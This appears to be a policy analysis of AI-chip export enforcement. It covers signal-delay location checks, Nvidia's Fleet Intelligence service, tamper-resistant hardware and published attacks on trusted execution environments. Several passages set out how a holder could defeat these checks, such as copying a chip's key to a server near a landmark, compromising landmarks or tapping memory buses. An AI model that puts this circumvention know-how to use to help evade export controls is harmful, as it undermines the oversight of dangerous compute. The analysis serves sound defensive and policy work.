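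Classing each stage of the route separately makes more sense. While the servers are in the reseller's warehouse, the adversary is covert and inspections can deter him. But he may have help from a state laboratory, which raises the standard for tamper-evident hardware. If the laboratory can open a chip and then remove the mark this leaves, an inspector won't be able to detect the tampering.

Chips also pass from one class to another after the first sale. A well-supervised cloud company might buy chips with weak physical protection, go bankrupt three years later and have its equipment auctioned to an unsupervised trading firm. The manufacturer can still update the firmware, but it can't add a tamper-resistant enclosure to a chip it has already sold. This seriously limits the value for export enforcement of any scheme that matches protection to the first buyer, because the protection has to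 suit the worst holder the chip is likely to reach during its useful life.

An operating licence could reduce the problem if the issuer required a new check at every sale. The trading firm would then receive chips that stop working when the old licence runs out. An undeclared sale would still evade this check if the previous owner kept requesting licences.

Once a chip is in China, its holder has much less reason to fear discovery, but may still have some. A Chinese company with foreign subsidiaries can lose contracts or access to suppliers, and a serial number found in its data centre can lead investigators to the reseller. The reseller has the most to fear, so tracing a chip may deter the next shipment even if nobody can recover the chip itself. But a laboratory that has no foreign business and doesn't care what happens to its supplier is openly adversarial in the full sense.

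O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware mechanisms may be most valuable where legal remedies can't be trusted. The mechanisms are also hardest to secure there, because a holder beyond legal reach can take all the time he needs to attack the chip.

### The 2026 tiers and the case for tamper evidence

By April 2026 Ansari had listed 20 proposed hardware-level mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated how ready each one was from the published literature, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Physical inspections and conventional export controls are usable now. Chip registries and software-based location checks need engineering but no fundamental research, while hardware off-switches still need research.

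The technology for disabling chips remotely also needs research, but the political problems may be harder to solve. Countries that import chips would give whoever controls the licences power over their infrastructure. An honest buyer in Malaysia would have to accept this dependence because someone else might smuggle chips. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

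Ansari divides adversaries into tiers by who they are and what they can do. Commercial actors want to avoid fees or reporting duties, and mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive countries can also attack selected chips physically. Nation-states have laboratories that can examine and alter a chip's circuits, though Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. A state poses a greater danger if it inserts a weakness during design or manufacture, because the weakness would then be present in an entire production run.

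These tiers describe capability better than the three classes of 2024 do, but they don't separately measure how much an adversary fears being caught. A state is always in the top tier, whether it is hiding a violation from inspectors or openly using smuggled chips. This matters for the standard Ansari proposes, under which protection should make it more expensive for the first two tiers to get around the mechanism than to comply with it, and should leave detectable evidence if a state attacks. The standard is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in countries that have agreed to let them in.

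This is a sensible standard for a treaty. A government that has signed one wants others to believe it is complying, so evidence of tampering would hurt it, and perfect hardware may never exist. Ansari's point about scale is also a good reason not to demand perfection. Suppose an attack costs $2 million to develop and then $5,000 a chip to carry out. Unlocking 800 chips worth $32 million would cost $6 million. At $50,000 a chip, it would cost $42 million, and the customer would lose money. A defence can therefore succeed even if a laboratory breaks it, as long as the laboratory has to repeat most of the work on every chip.

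Diverted chips fit the standard less well. A buyer whom the United States has refused a licence can't comply at any price, so he will instead compare the cost of an attack with the price of weaker legal chips or of renting computing power abroad. No US inspector will visit his data centre. An inspector in the transit country may discover that a chip is missing, but once it is in China, a mark on its casing matters only if the chip comes back, perhaps for repair or resale.

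## 2024–2026: checking where a chip is by signal delay

Inspectors are unlikely to examine a chip once it is in China, but a regulator can ask for evidence that every exported chip is outside China. The 2024 location study from IAPS is mostly about how a chip could provide that evidence when its holder is willing to cheat.

### Why satellite signals and internet addresses are not enough

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The civilian signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and make the receiver report a false position. IAPS cites researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without setting off any alarm on board. Imitating the signals is easier for someone with a diverted chip, because the receiver is in their own building.

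GPS would also be unreliable for honest owners, because metal and radio interference in data centres block or distort faint satellite signals, and an AI chip has little room for an antenna. Some experimental receivers resist fake signals, but they typically need extra hardware, such as several antennas. Encrypted GPS signals exist only for military use.

Internet addresses are even less closely tied to a place. Public records show roughly where the holder of an address is, but a chip's owner can send traffic through a rented machine in another country, and the verifier then sees that machine's address. Methods that rely on nearby Wi-Fi networks have a similar problem. IAPS cites a demonstration against these methods that was done for less than $120.

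In all these cases the verifier depends on information that the holder can replace. Measuring signal delay largely avoids this, because the holder can't make a signal travel faster than light.

### How the delay test works

A landmark server is a trusted server at a known location. It sends the chip the random number that begins an attestation check and starts a clock, which it stops when the signed reply arrives. Half of the measured time is the one-way time, which limits how far away the chip can be:

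distance ≤ one-way time × 200 km per millisecond (light in glass fibre)

distance ≤ one-way time × 300 km per millisecond (light in a vacuum)

The vacuum bound holds whatever equipment the holder buys, while the fibre bound holds as long as the signal travels through ordinary fibre-optic cable. Halving the round-trip time gives a valid bound even if the signal returns by a different route, because the two routes together are at least twice the straight-line distance between the chip and the landmark. The landmark times the signal using only its own clock, so the holder gains nothing by resetting the chip's clock.

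Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore after 5 milliseconds. The one-way time is 2.5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 500 km by the fibre bound and within 750 km by the vacuum bound. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. It could be anywhere in Singapore, much of Malaysia or part of Indonesia. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could be renting it.

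The time the chip takes to sign counts as travel time. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, it adds 1 millisecond to the one-way time and 300 km to the vacuum bound. A verifier could subtract the shortest signing time the manufacturer has measured on that model. If it subtracted the average instead, an unusually fast reply would make the chip look closer than it is.

The holder of a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, can easily delay its replies, but that makes the chip look farther away, so it still fails the location check. A relay in Singapore doesn't help either, because it would have to forward the landmark's random number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip's signature, which takes at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The relay can't prepare the signature in advance because the landmark chooses a new number each time.

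Adding delay helps a cheat if the verifier is trying to estimate the chip's position. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues, in which a target that delayed its replies could shift its apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. IAPS therefore distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier problem of confirming that it is not in a restricted country. For the easier problem, the regulator can set a time limit and treat any chip that replies too late as unverified.

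The limit is twice the distance from the landmark to the nearest point in China, divided by the speed of the signal.

| Landmark | Nearest point in China (approximate) | Time limit, fibre bound | Time limit, vacuum bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 ms | 13 ms |
| Osaka | 950 km | 9.5 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Seoul | 350 km | 3.5 ms | 2.3 ms |

Near a border, the time limit for a reply becomes too short to be practical. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad as the chip's location only if the reply came back within a millisecond.

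### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

IAPS applied the fibre bound to real network measurements in two hypothetical cases. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka.

In one case the company installs the chip in Tokyo. Signals between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way on average, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. IAPS concluded that this chip could not plausibly be in China. In the other case the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. Signals between Shanghai and Osaka took 24.24 milliseconds on average, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers Japan and most of China, so the regulator can't tell where the chip is, but has good reason to investigate.

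The Tokyo chip barely passes, because the nearest corner of China is about 950 km from Osaka and the limit is 933 km. With the vacuum bound, the same measurement gives a limit of 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, so the honest owner fails. IAPS calls this a false negative. After trying the vacuum bound on real landmark measurements, it expected false negatives to be common, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases.

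This is because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart, and passed through Stockholm twice. In a more extreme case, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. A chip that took that long to answer could be almost anywhere on Earth under the fibre bound.

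With so many false negatives, a failed test is very weak evidence that a chip was diverted. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips are in China and fail the test. If half of the other 99,000 also fail, the regulator has 50,500 failures to look into, and only about 2% of them are diverted chips. If only 2% of the honest chips fail, there are 2,980 failures, and about a third are diverted chips. The regulator would not have to visit every chip separately, since chips in the same building tend to pass or fail together.

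Repeating the test should help. Congestion can only slow a signal down, so the fastest of a hundred replies gives a tighter limit on the chip's distance than the average that IAPS used in its two cases. Repetition gives a chip that is where it should be more chances to pass. It would not help a chip in Shanghai meet the 6.3-millisecond limit for a reply to Osaka, because the signal would need about 9 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

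A closer landmark would help more. If a server in Tokyo got a reply from the Tokyo chip within 2 milliseconds, the vacuum bound would be 300 km, and the chip would pass easily.

### The cost of more landmarks

IAPS thought in 2024 that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough for the whole world. A few would cover each region far from restricted countries, such as South America or Australia, while places close to those countries would need about one per major city. IAPS very tentatively estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Running 50 servers would therefore cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year. IAPS estimated that the whole solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

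Later estimates are much higher. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each. Avellar and Grunewald put the total at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Part of the increase would pay for a better test, because more landmarks mean shorter distances between chips and landmarks, so fewer chips fail wrongly.

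The 800 chips in the earlier example are worth $32 million, more than twice the annual cost of even the largest network for protecting such chips.

### Private lines and compromised landmarks

A regulator might try to save money by calibrating the test instead of adding landmarks. It would measure how fast signals usually travel in a region and calculate distances from that speed, not from the physical speed limit. The signal between Tokyo and Osaka covered about 400 km in 4.665 milliseconds, or 86 km per millisecond. If the regulator rounds this up to 100, the distance limit for the Tokyo chip falls from 933 km to 467 km, and the honest owner passes comfortably.

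A calibrated test assumes ordinary connections, but a private fibre line avoids much of the congestion and many of the detours. If such a line cut the one-way time from Shanghai to Osaka to 8 milliseconds, the calibrated test would put the chip within 800 km of Osaka and wrongly clear it. The fibre bound would give 1,600 km, so the chip would still fail. Private lines therefore mainly threaten calibrated tests. IAPS found that published research on delay-based location mostly assumed that adversaries would not have them.

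IAPS estimated that a single leased fibre might cost $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those prices, a line from Shanghai to Osaka, about 850 miles, would cost roughly $1 million to $15 million a year. This might be too much for a reseller's customer with 800 chips. But a single line could carry the replies of many thousands of chips, and IAPS thought many potential adversaries already had access to private lines for other purposes.

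Because light travels faster through air or space than through glass, radio and laser links can in principle beat the fibre bound, but not the vacuum bound. IAPS considered such links much harder to use than private fibre, since the signal would have to switch from cable to radio or laser and back, and each switch takes time.

An adversary could also attack the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. Whoever controls one can report a short delay for any chip. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that an adversary who manipulates a third of the landmarks can shift a target's apparent position by about 700 km. Falsely showing that a chip is outside China would take only one compromised landmark if a fast reply to one landmark is enough to clear a chip, so a cautious regulator would want two landmarks to agree. Landmarks inside China would allow more precise measurements, but Chinese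 agents could physically access them, and a test that only has to show a chip is outside China doesn't need them.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method can't detect diversion while chips are being shipped or stored. Many of the smuggling schemes that researchers described in 2023 and 2024 move the chips at this stage. The reseller in the earlier example could take delivery of 100 servers, leave them in their crates and send them on to China before any of them had contacted a landmark.

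The seller could limit this by requiring every chip to answer within, say, 60 days of delivery and at regular intervals afterwards. A missing answer would not prove diversion, because chips break down and owners switch them off. But breakdowns may be rarer than the 5% a year that CNAS guessed in 2023. Avellar and Grunewald cite an operational study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, a buyer of 800 chips would lose about four a year, so breakdowns alone would be unlikely to explain 100 chips that stopped answering.

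A laboratory in China would not have to explain why its chips had stopped responding to location checks, so only a region lock that works offline could stop it from using them.

### From a prototype to Nvidia's software

Developers have already tried a version of the method on Nvidia's H100, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary but successful. According to Transformer, it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service that runs customers' software in Google's data centres. This suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks instead of building them, though it would then have to trust the cloud company. A prototype on cooperative hardware shows that the chip can answer and that a server can time the reply, but not how often honest owners in many countries would fail the check or how well the system would stand up to a determined cheat.

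Location checks drew political support and opposition in 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore them in July, and a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make them compulsory for exported chips. Transformer reported that US industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full technical review first. Nvidia also risked losing foreign customers' trust. China's cybersecurity regulator had summoned the company to ask whether its chips contained backdoors.

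In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reported that installation would be optional and that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. The software would come first to Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, because they have more attestation features. Nvidia said the software could not control or disable a chip.

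Nvidia said less about location in its own blog post. It described an optional service for monitoring power use, temperature, errors and software settings, and denied that its chips had "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". That denial is compatible with a delay test, which needs no tracking device. But as the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* observed, the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine where a chip was. A second Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, pointed out that an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers, who could decline to install it.

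### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia later made the service generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings on the chips, their connections and the host machine to Nvidia's cloud, and it can't change any settings. It also runs an attestation check of each chip's firmware once a day or on demand, and an Nvidia server returns a pass or fail result.

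This attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but can't verify them cryptographically. For those chips, the inventory depends on software running on the customer's own machine. The H100 prototype indicates that the obstacle is not entirely in the hardware. In December 2025, Nvidia was considering options for earlier generations.

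The technical introduction describes no timing test. At least some of the location information comes from the customer. According to the *Inventory* page of Nvidia's user guide, the operator enrols each server and gives the agent the name of a "compute zone", which the service uses to group machines by site. The operator could give the same name to a server in another country, so the zones are not evidence that the software can detect where the hardware is, although Tom's Hardware took them as a sign that it can.

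Field names in the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show that the service also stores a location for each machine and each zone. They don't show whether that location comes from signal timing, an internet address or the customer. For an export check, the source matters more than anything else about the tool, because the three differ greatly in how easy they are to falsify.

Auditors can ask for an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. A valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, as Nvidia's *Reports* explains. A company therefore can't edit the list undetected before handing it over, but a false location already in the system will still appear in the report under a valid signature.

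The reports also record when each server joined and left the service, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. If 50 servers disappeared from the list in March, an auditor could ask what happened to them, but would need another record to ask about servers that never joined.

### Who has to run it

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence, until then optional, would be mandatory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to certain AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States, so that Commerce Department audits can verify which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would check customer sites after delivery. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but that total doesn't show how many were in countries with a high risk of diversion.

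The requirement covers the kind of front company in the bulk-order scheme that Grunewald and Aird described in 2023. That company would buy 8,000 chips a year and keep only 1,600 for real customers. If it enrols only those 1,600, Fleet Intelligence will produce an accurate report in which every enrolled chip passes. To notice the missing chips, an auditor has to compare the report with the invoices, which list all 8,000. Nvidia can easily make this comparison only for chips it sold directly.

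Small resellers and shell companies seem to fall outside the requirement, since they are not cloud providers. The requirement's effect on covered companies depends on what happens to those that refuse or submit incomplete inventories. Nvidia had not disclosed any specific enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The most obvious penalty would be to stop selling to these companies, which would matter to any that hope to buy again.

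The visits to customer sites could cover some of these gaps, because a visitor can count servers that the company did not enrol if they are still on site. Nvidia said it would continue the visits to make sure that chips "remain where they are permitted to be", as quoted in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the tool's location check. Nvidia has released the agent's source code, so outsiders can see what it collects. That helps a customer who fears a backdoor, but an export official needs to know how often the check is wrong. A proper trial would place chips at known sites, let a hostile team try to disguise the location of some, and report how many undisguised chips failed and how many disguised ones passed.

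### What happens if someone copies the key

Even if the landmarks in such a trial timed every reply correctly, a valid signature within 5 milliseconds would prove only that a device with the chip's secret key is within 750 km of Singapore. That device is certain to be the chip only if nobody can extract the key. If the chip's holder has copied the key to an ordinary server near Singapore, the server can answer every challenge almost at once while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

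Better timing does not prevent this. The copy is near the landmark, so it also passes under the vacuum bound, and it would pass more reliably than the honest chip in Tokyo. The real chip would not expose the fraud by answering at the same time, because its holder can keep it off the internet. An inspector who asked to see the chip would discover the fraud, but the delay test was meant to make most inspections unnecessary.

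IAPS acknowledged that its scheme assumes the chip can keep its key secret, and it left the detailed design of that protection to later research. But it called for a different key in each chip, so a cheat would have to extract 800 keys to hide 800 chips. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how well a chip protects its key from someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

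## 2024–2026: physical tampering by whoever holds the chip

The holder of a diverted chip can try to copy its key or disable its region lock by tampering with the firmware, the circuit board, the package around the chip or the silicon itself. Attacks closer to the silicon usually take more skill, more expensive equipment and more time per chip.

### From firmware to silicon

An attacker who runs his own firmware on a chip's security processor could skip a licence check or make the chip falsely report that everything is in order. He needs good programmers but often no laboratory, and he can copy the finished attack to every chip with the same flaw. The main defence is a chip that runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The manufacturer can issue a patch when someone finds a flaw. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists what a machine needs, for each flaw, before others can trust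 its attestation again.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret behind the processor's signing keys. An update can fix the vulnerability, but an attacker who has already extracted the secret still has it.

The circuit board carries signals between the processor and other components. An adversary who taps or rewires it can read data in transit, feed the processor false data or substitute a component. An electronics hobbyist can do some of this with a soldering iron, a microscope and second-hand test equipment. Designers can defend the board by encrypting the data that crosses it and having the chip reject any data altered on the way.

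An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package, with stacks of memory beside the processor. Data moving between them never reaches the board, so an adversary has to get inside the package to read it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory stacks or the direct links between H100s. The B100, from the Blackwell generation, encrypts both. Working inside the package requires equipment that can remove and reattach delicate parts without ruining them. As a defence, O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the parts so that they check each other's identities and will not run in a new combination. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

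An adversary who can work on the silicon could read a stored key or alter the circuit that performs a check. This requires tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits microscopic amounts of material, and engineers who can find the right few transistors among 80 billion. Chip factories use similar methods to find manufacturing faults, so the expertise exists wherever companies make advanced chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper. But according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the smallest features of AI chips are now finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Designers can also avoid storing secrets on the chip, or spread a check over so many circuits that altering them all is impractical.

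### The edge of the chip

How deep into the hardware an adversary has to go depends largely on the designer. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2025 USENIX Security paper. They argue that good design could have stopped most of the attacks.

They place the security boundary at the edge of the chip. A board's features are between a hundred and a million times larger than a chip's, and its signals are easier to interpret, so tampering with a board is far cheaper. The designer should therefore distrust everything outside the chip. Secrets should leave the chip only in encrypted form, the chip should check every incoming program and message, and every component should have to prove its identity. Tapping the wires then yields nothing useful, and the adversary has to attack the chip itself.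 Most of the systems in the review lacked these protections, probably because their makers had not planned for physical attackers.

An adversary can also disturb a chip's power supply just as it runs a security check, or infer a key from the power the chip draws. Harrison and colleagues classify these as attacks on the board because the chip stays intact. They advise designers to repeat important checks at random intervals and to limit how often outsiders can make the chip use a long-lived key. That limit matters for location proofs because the chip uses such a key every time it responds to a landmark's challenge. If the chip signed any number it received, the holder could make it sign thousands of times while he measured its power draw. It should therefore respond only to challenges signed by the landmark.

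Microsoft learned much of this from its game consoles. The first Xbox sent a secret key across the board unencrypted because Microsoft wrongly assumed that amateurs could not read such fast signals. The Xbox 360 was much better designed, but hobbyists still found ways in, and once drilled into the package of a disc-drive controller to cut a single wire. For the Xbox One, Microsoft treated everything outside the main chip as hostile, and as of 2025 Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful tampering with it.

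But Microsoft could ignore attacks on the silicon, because they would cost more than the few video games a player might steal were worth. The customer in the earlier example has 800 chips worth $32 million, so the same attacks could be worth their cost. Harrison and colleagues accept that a state could realistically attack the silicon. They still recommend protecting the board, because a state that can't get in through the board has to attack the silicon, which is harder.

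Their review is less encouraging about tamper-evident hardware. Researchers have done very little to measure how subtle a board attack can be, and most test their detection methods on examples they chose themselves. An inspector who finds no sign of tampering therefore can't say how likely he was to miss one. Inspection also can't protect a board while the adversary has it, when only protections built into the hardware can work.

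### Cheap attacks on trusted execution environments

Academic teams have used access to a machine's memory hardware to break Intel's trusted execution environments, SGX and TDX, and AMD's current version, SEV-SNP.

ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes BadRAM, an attack in which researchers tampered with memory modules and faked AMD's attestation reports. In 2025 the Battering RAM team gained access to SGX-protected memory, according to Intel's *Encrypted Memory Frameworks*. That September another team disclosed WireTap, which took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could forge SGX attestations, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. A month later the WireTap researchers disclosed an attack on newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,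 2026) reports that this attack extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine.

| Attack | Equipment | Affected products |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Under $10 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | A custom-built device | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; Nvidia's GPU attestation |

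An earlier study estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than a hundredth of that, using second-hand parts and simple tools, and say that hobbyists could do the same. Threat models that assumed only well-funded laboratories could carry out such attacks were therefore wrong.

TEE.fail affects Nvidia GPUs because their protected mode depends on the host processor. A remote customer checks a signed statement from that processor together with the GPU's own report, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains for Intel hosts. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to pass this check while running GPU work without any protection. They could also present a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

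The extracted key belonged to the Intel processor, not the GPU. A delay test that relies on a key inside the GPU therefore still works against this attack, provided the landmark requires a response from a specific chip. If it accepts a response from any genuine Nvidia chip, one untampered chip in Singapore can pass the test on behalf of a whole data centre in Shenzhen.

No one has published a theft of a GPU key, but that is only mildly reassuring. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Researchers have had years to study Intel's and AMD's versions but much less time to study Nvidia's.

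### Why the makers call these attacks out of scope

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD had also declined to fix a related weakness described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a public statement.

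This position makes sense for the cloud business. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, since someone has to install a device in each one. Academic designs often make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, proposes using H100s to attest properties of large AI models, but excludes tapped memory connections and swapped GPUs from its threat model. Those attacks are among the first that an adversary holding the hardware would try.

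Chipmakers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to fix a flaw that exposed its security processor to a physical attack, as it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But the weakness behind TEE.fail is in the circuit that encrypts memory, and Intel has indicated that no update can change that circuit on existing processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, server processors gave up some of the protection of earlier consumer models to encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

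Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only machines verified to be in a secure cloud site, or only individual processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. For export enforcement the advice is circular, because officials want the key to prove where a machine is, but they can trust the key only if they already know where the machine is.

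### One chip at a time or all at once

TEE.fail requires hands-on work on a machine, but some attacks on the same protections need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported one in 2026 called Fabricked, which could forge AMD's attestation reports. Its developers claimed a 100% success rate. Once such an attack exists, running it on another machine takes almost no effort.

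The total cost of unlocking n chips is roughly

D + n × c

where D is the cost of developing the attack and c the cost of applying it to one chip. The earlier example put D at $2 million and c at $5,000 or $50,000. Suppose that the adversary could instead exploit a universal flaw, which costs $20 million to find and $50 a chip to use.

| | 10 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap work on each chip | $2.05 million | $52 million |
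| Expensive work on each chip | $2.5 million | $502 million |
| Universal flaw | $20 million | $20.5 million |
| Price of the chips at $40,000 each | $0.4 million | $400 million |

For an adversary with 10 chips, no attack is worth developing. With 10,000, exploiting a universal flaw costs about $2,050 a chip and an attack that needs cheap work on each chip costs about $5,200, both far less than a chip is worth. Only expensive work on each chip would make the attack cost more than that. Forcing the adversary to handle every chip is therefore not enough unless the work on each one is also hard. WireTap copied an Intel key in 45 minutes. If copying a GPU's key took as long, four technicians could process 10,000 chips in about a year.

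If someone published the universal flaw, even the small company with 16 smuggled chips could exploit it for $800. An attack that takes $50,000 of work per chip would cost the company $800,000, more than its chips are worth.

Some attacks fall between the two kinds. Chuang and colleagues had to open a machine to get its key, but could then use it to sign false reports for any number of Intel processors. One stolen key is enough if the verifier accepts any genuine key, at least until the manufacturer revokes the stolen one. If the verifier requires a particular key from each registered chip, as IAPS proposed for location checks, the adversary has to repeat the attack on every chip.

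O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to make a universal flaw less valuable. Manufacturers could correct known flaws in each new generation, so that attackers have to start over about every two years. They could also vary the security circuits within a generation. If 10,000 chips were split among four designs, and each design needed its own $20 million attack, unlocking all the chips would cost about $80 million, which is still only a fifth of what they are worth. Correcting flaws in new generations doesn't affect the chips China already has, which its laboratories might keep using for longer than an American cloud company would.

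### Enclosures that destroy the key

A manufacturer could make each chip harder to tamper with by putting it inside an enclosure with sensors that detect when someone opens it, so that the device erases its keys or disables itself. Commercial security modules, which companies use to store cryptographic keys, already do this. O'Gara and colleagues call such hardware tamper-respondent. For AI chips, their paper also lists more drastic options from the research literature, including a thin layer of reactive particles that would burn the chip.

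A tamper response that destroys the chip raises the adversary's costs because each failed attempt ruins a chip. If a share s of attempts succeed, he ruins (1 − s)/s chips for each one he unlocks. At a 50% success rate, he loses one $40,000 chip for every chip he unlocks, but at 90% he loses only one for every nine, which adds about $4,400 to the cost of each unlocked chip. Enclosures must therefore stay difficult to open even after he has practised on a few hundred.

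False alarms can also make honest owners lose chips. If one enclosure in a thousand raises a false alarm each year, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose 10, worth $400,000, and each loss could interrupt a training run that involves thousands of other chips. Those 10 are fewer than the 45 that would need replacing anyway at the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite for a US supercomputing centre. But the owner may also have to stop opening the servers for repairs.

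Sensors need power, but a diverted chip may spend weeks unplugged in a crate. A battery or a constant power supply during transport can keep the sensors running. Alternatively, the device can derive the chip's key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the device can no longer compute the key, even if the power was off at the time.

Most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on high-performance AI chips, and that outsiders may find this hard to do without the manufacturers' help. They suggest starting with programmable chips that researchers can configure themselves.

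They define tamper-proof hardware as hardware that no relevant adversary has the skill and money to defeat. By this definition, the "tamperproof" silicon that BIS described in 2023 might be tamper-proof against a reseller but only tamper-resistant against a state.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, assume that states will be among the attackers. They wrote the report for ARIA, a British government research agency. Aarne had also co-written the CNAS proposal for a security module on every chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would place a second processor alongside the AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. This guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and commit it to rules about what it will do. The guarantee is flexible because the rules could change later.

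Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security hardware is good enough for this, because its makers designed it for less dangerous adversaries and rushed to release it. Buyers usually can't judge a chip's security, so they don't reward makers for taking longer. The report suggests building on projects whose designs anyone can examine, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which develop security hardware, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

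These components exist, but the complete flexHEG was still a proposal in 2025. Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to be the difficult part. Engineers can prove mathematically that software or a logic design meets its specification, but they have no comparable way to prove that a metal mesh will stop an intruder with unfamiliar tools.

The report also covers what to do if rival countries don't trust each other's hardware. Each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. The sides could also build separate enclosures, one inside the other. In the report's hypothetical example, this raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, or from $2,000 to $4,000 on a $40,000 chip.

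Export enforcement doesn't require China to trust the chips, because China isn't supposed to have them. But a legitimate buyer in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates has reason to ask whether the guarantee processor contains an American backdoor. Adding a second processor from a country the buyer trusts might reassure them.

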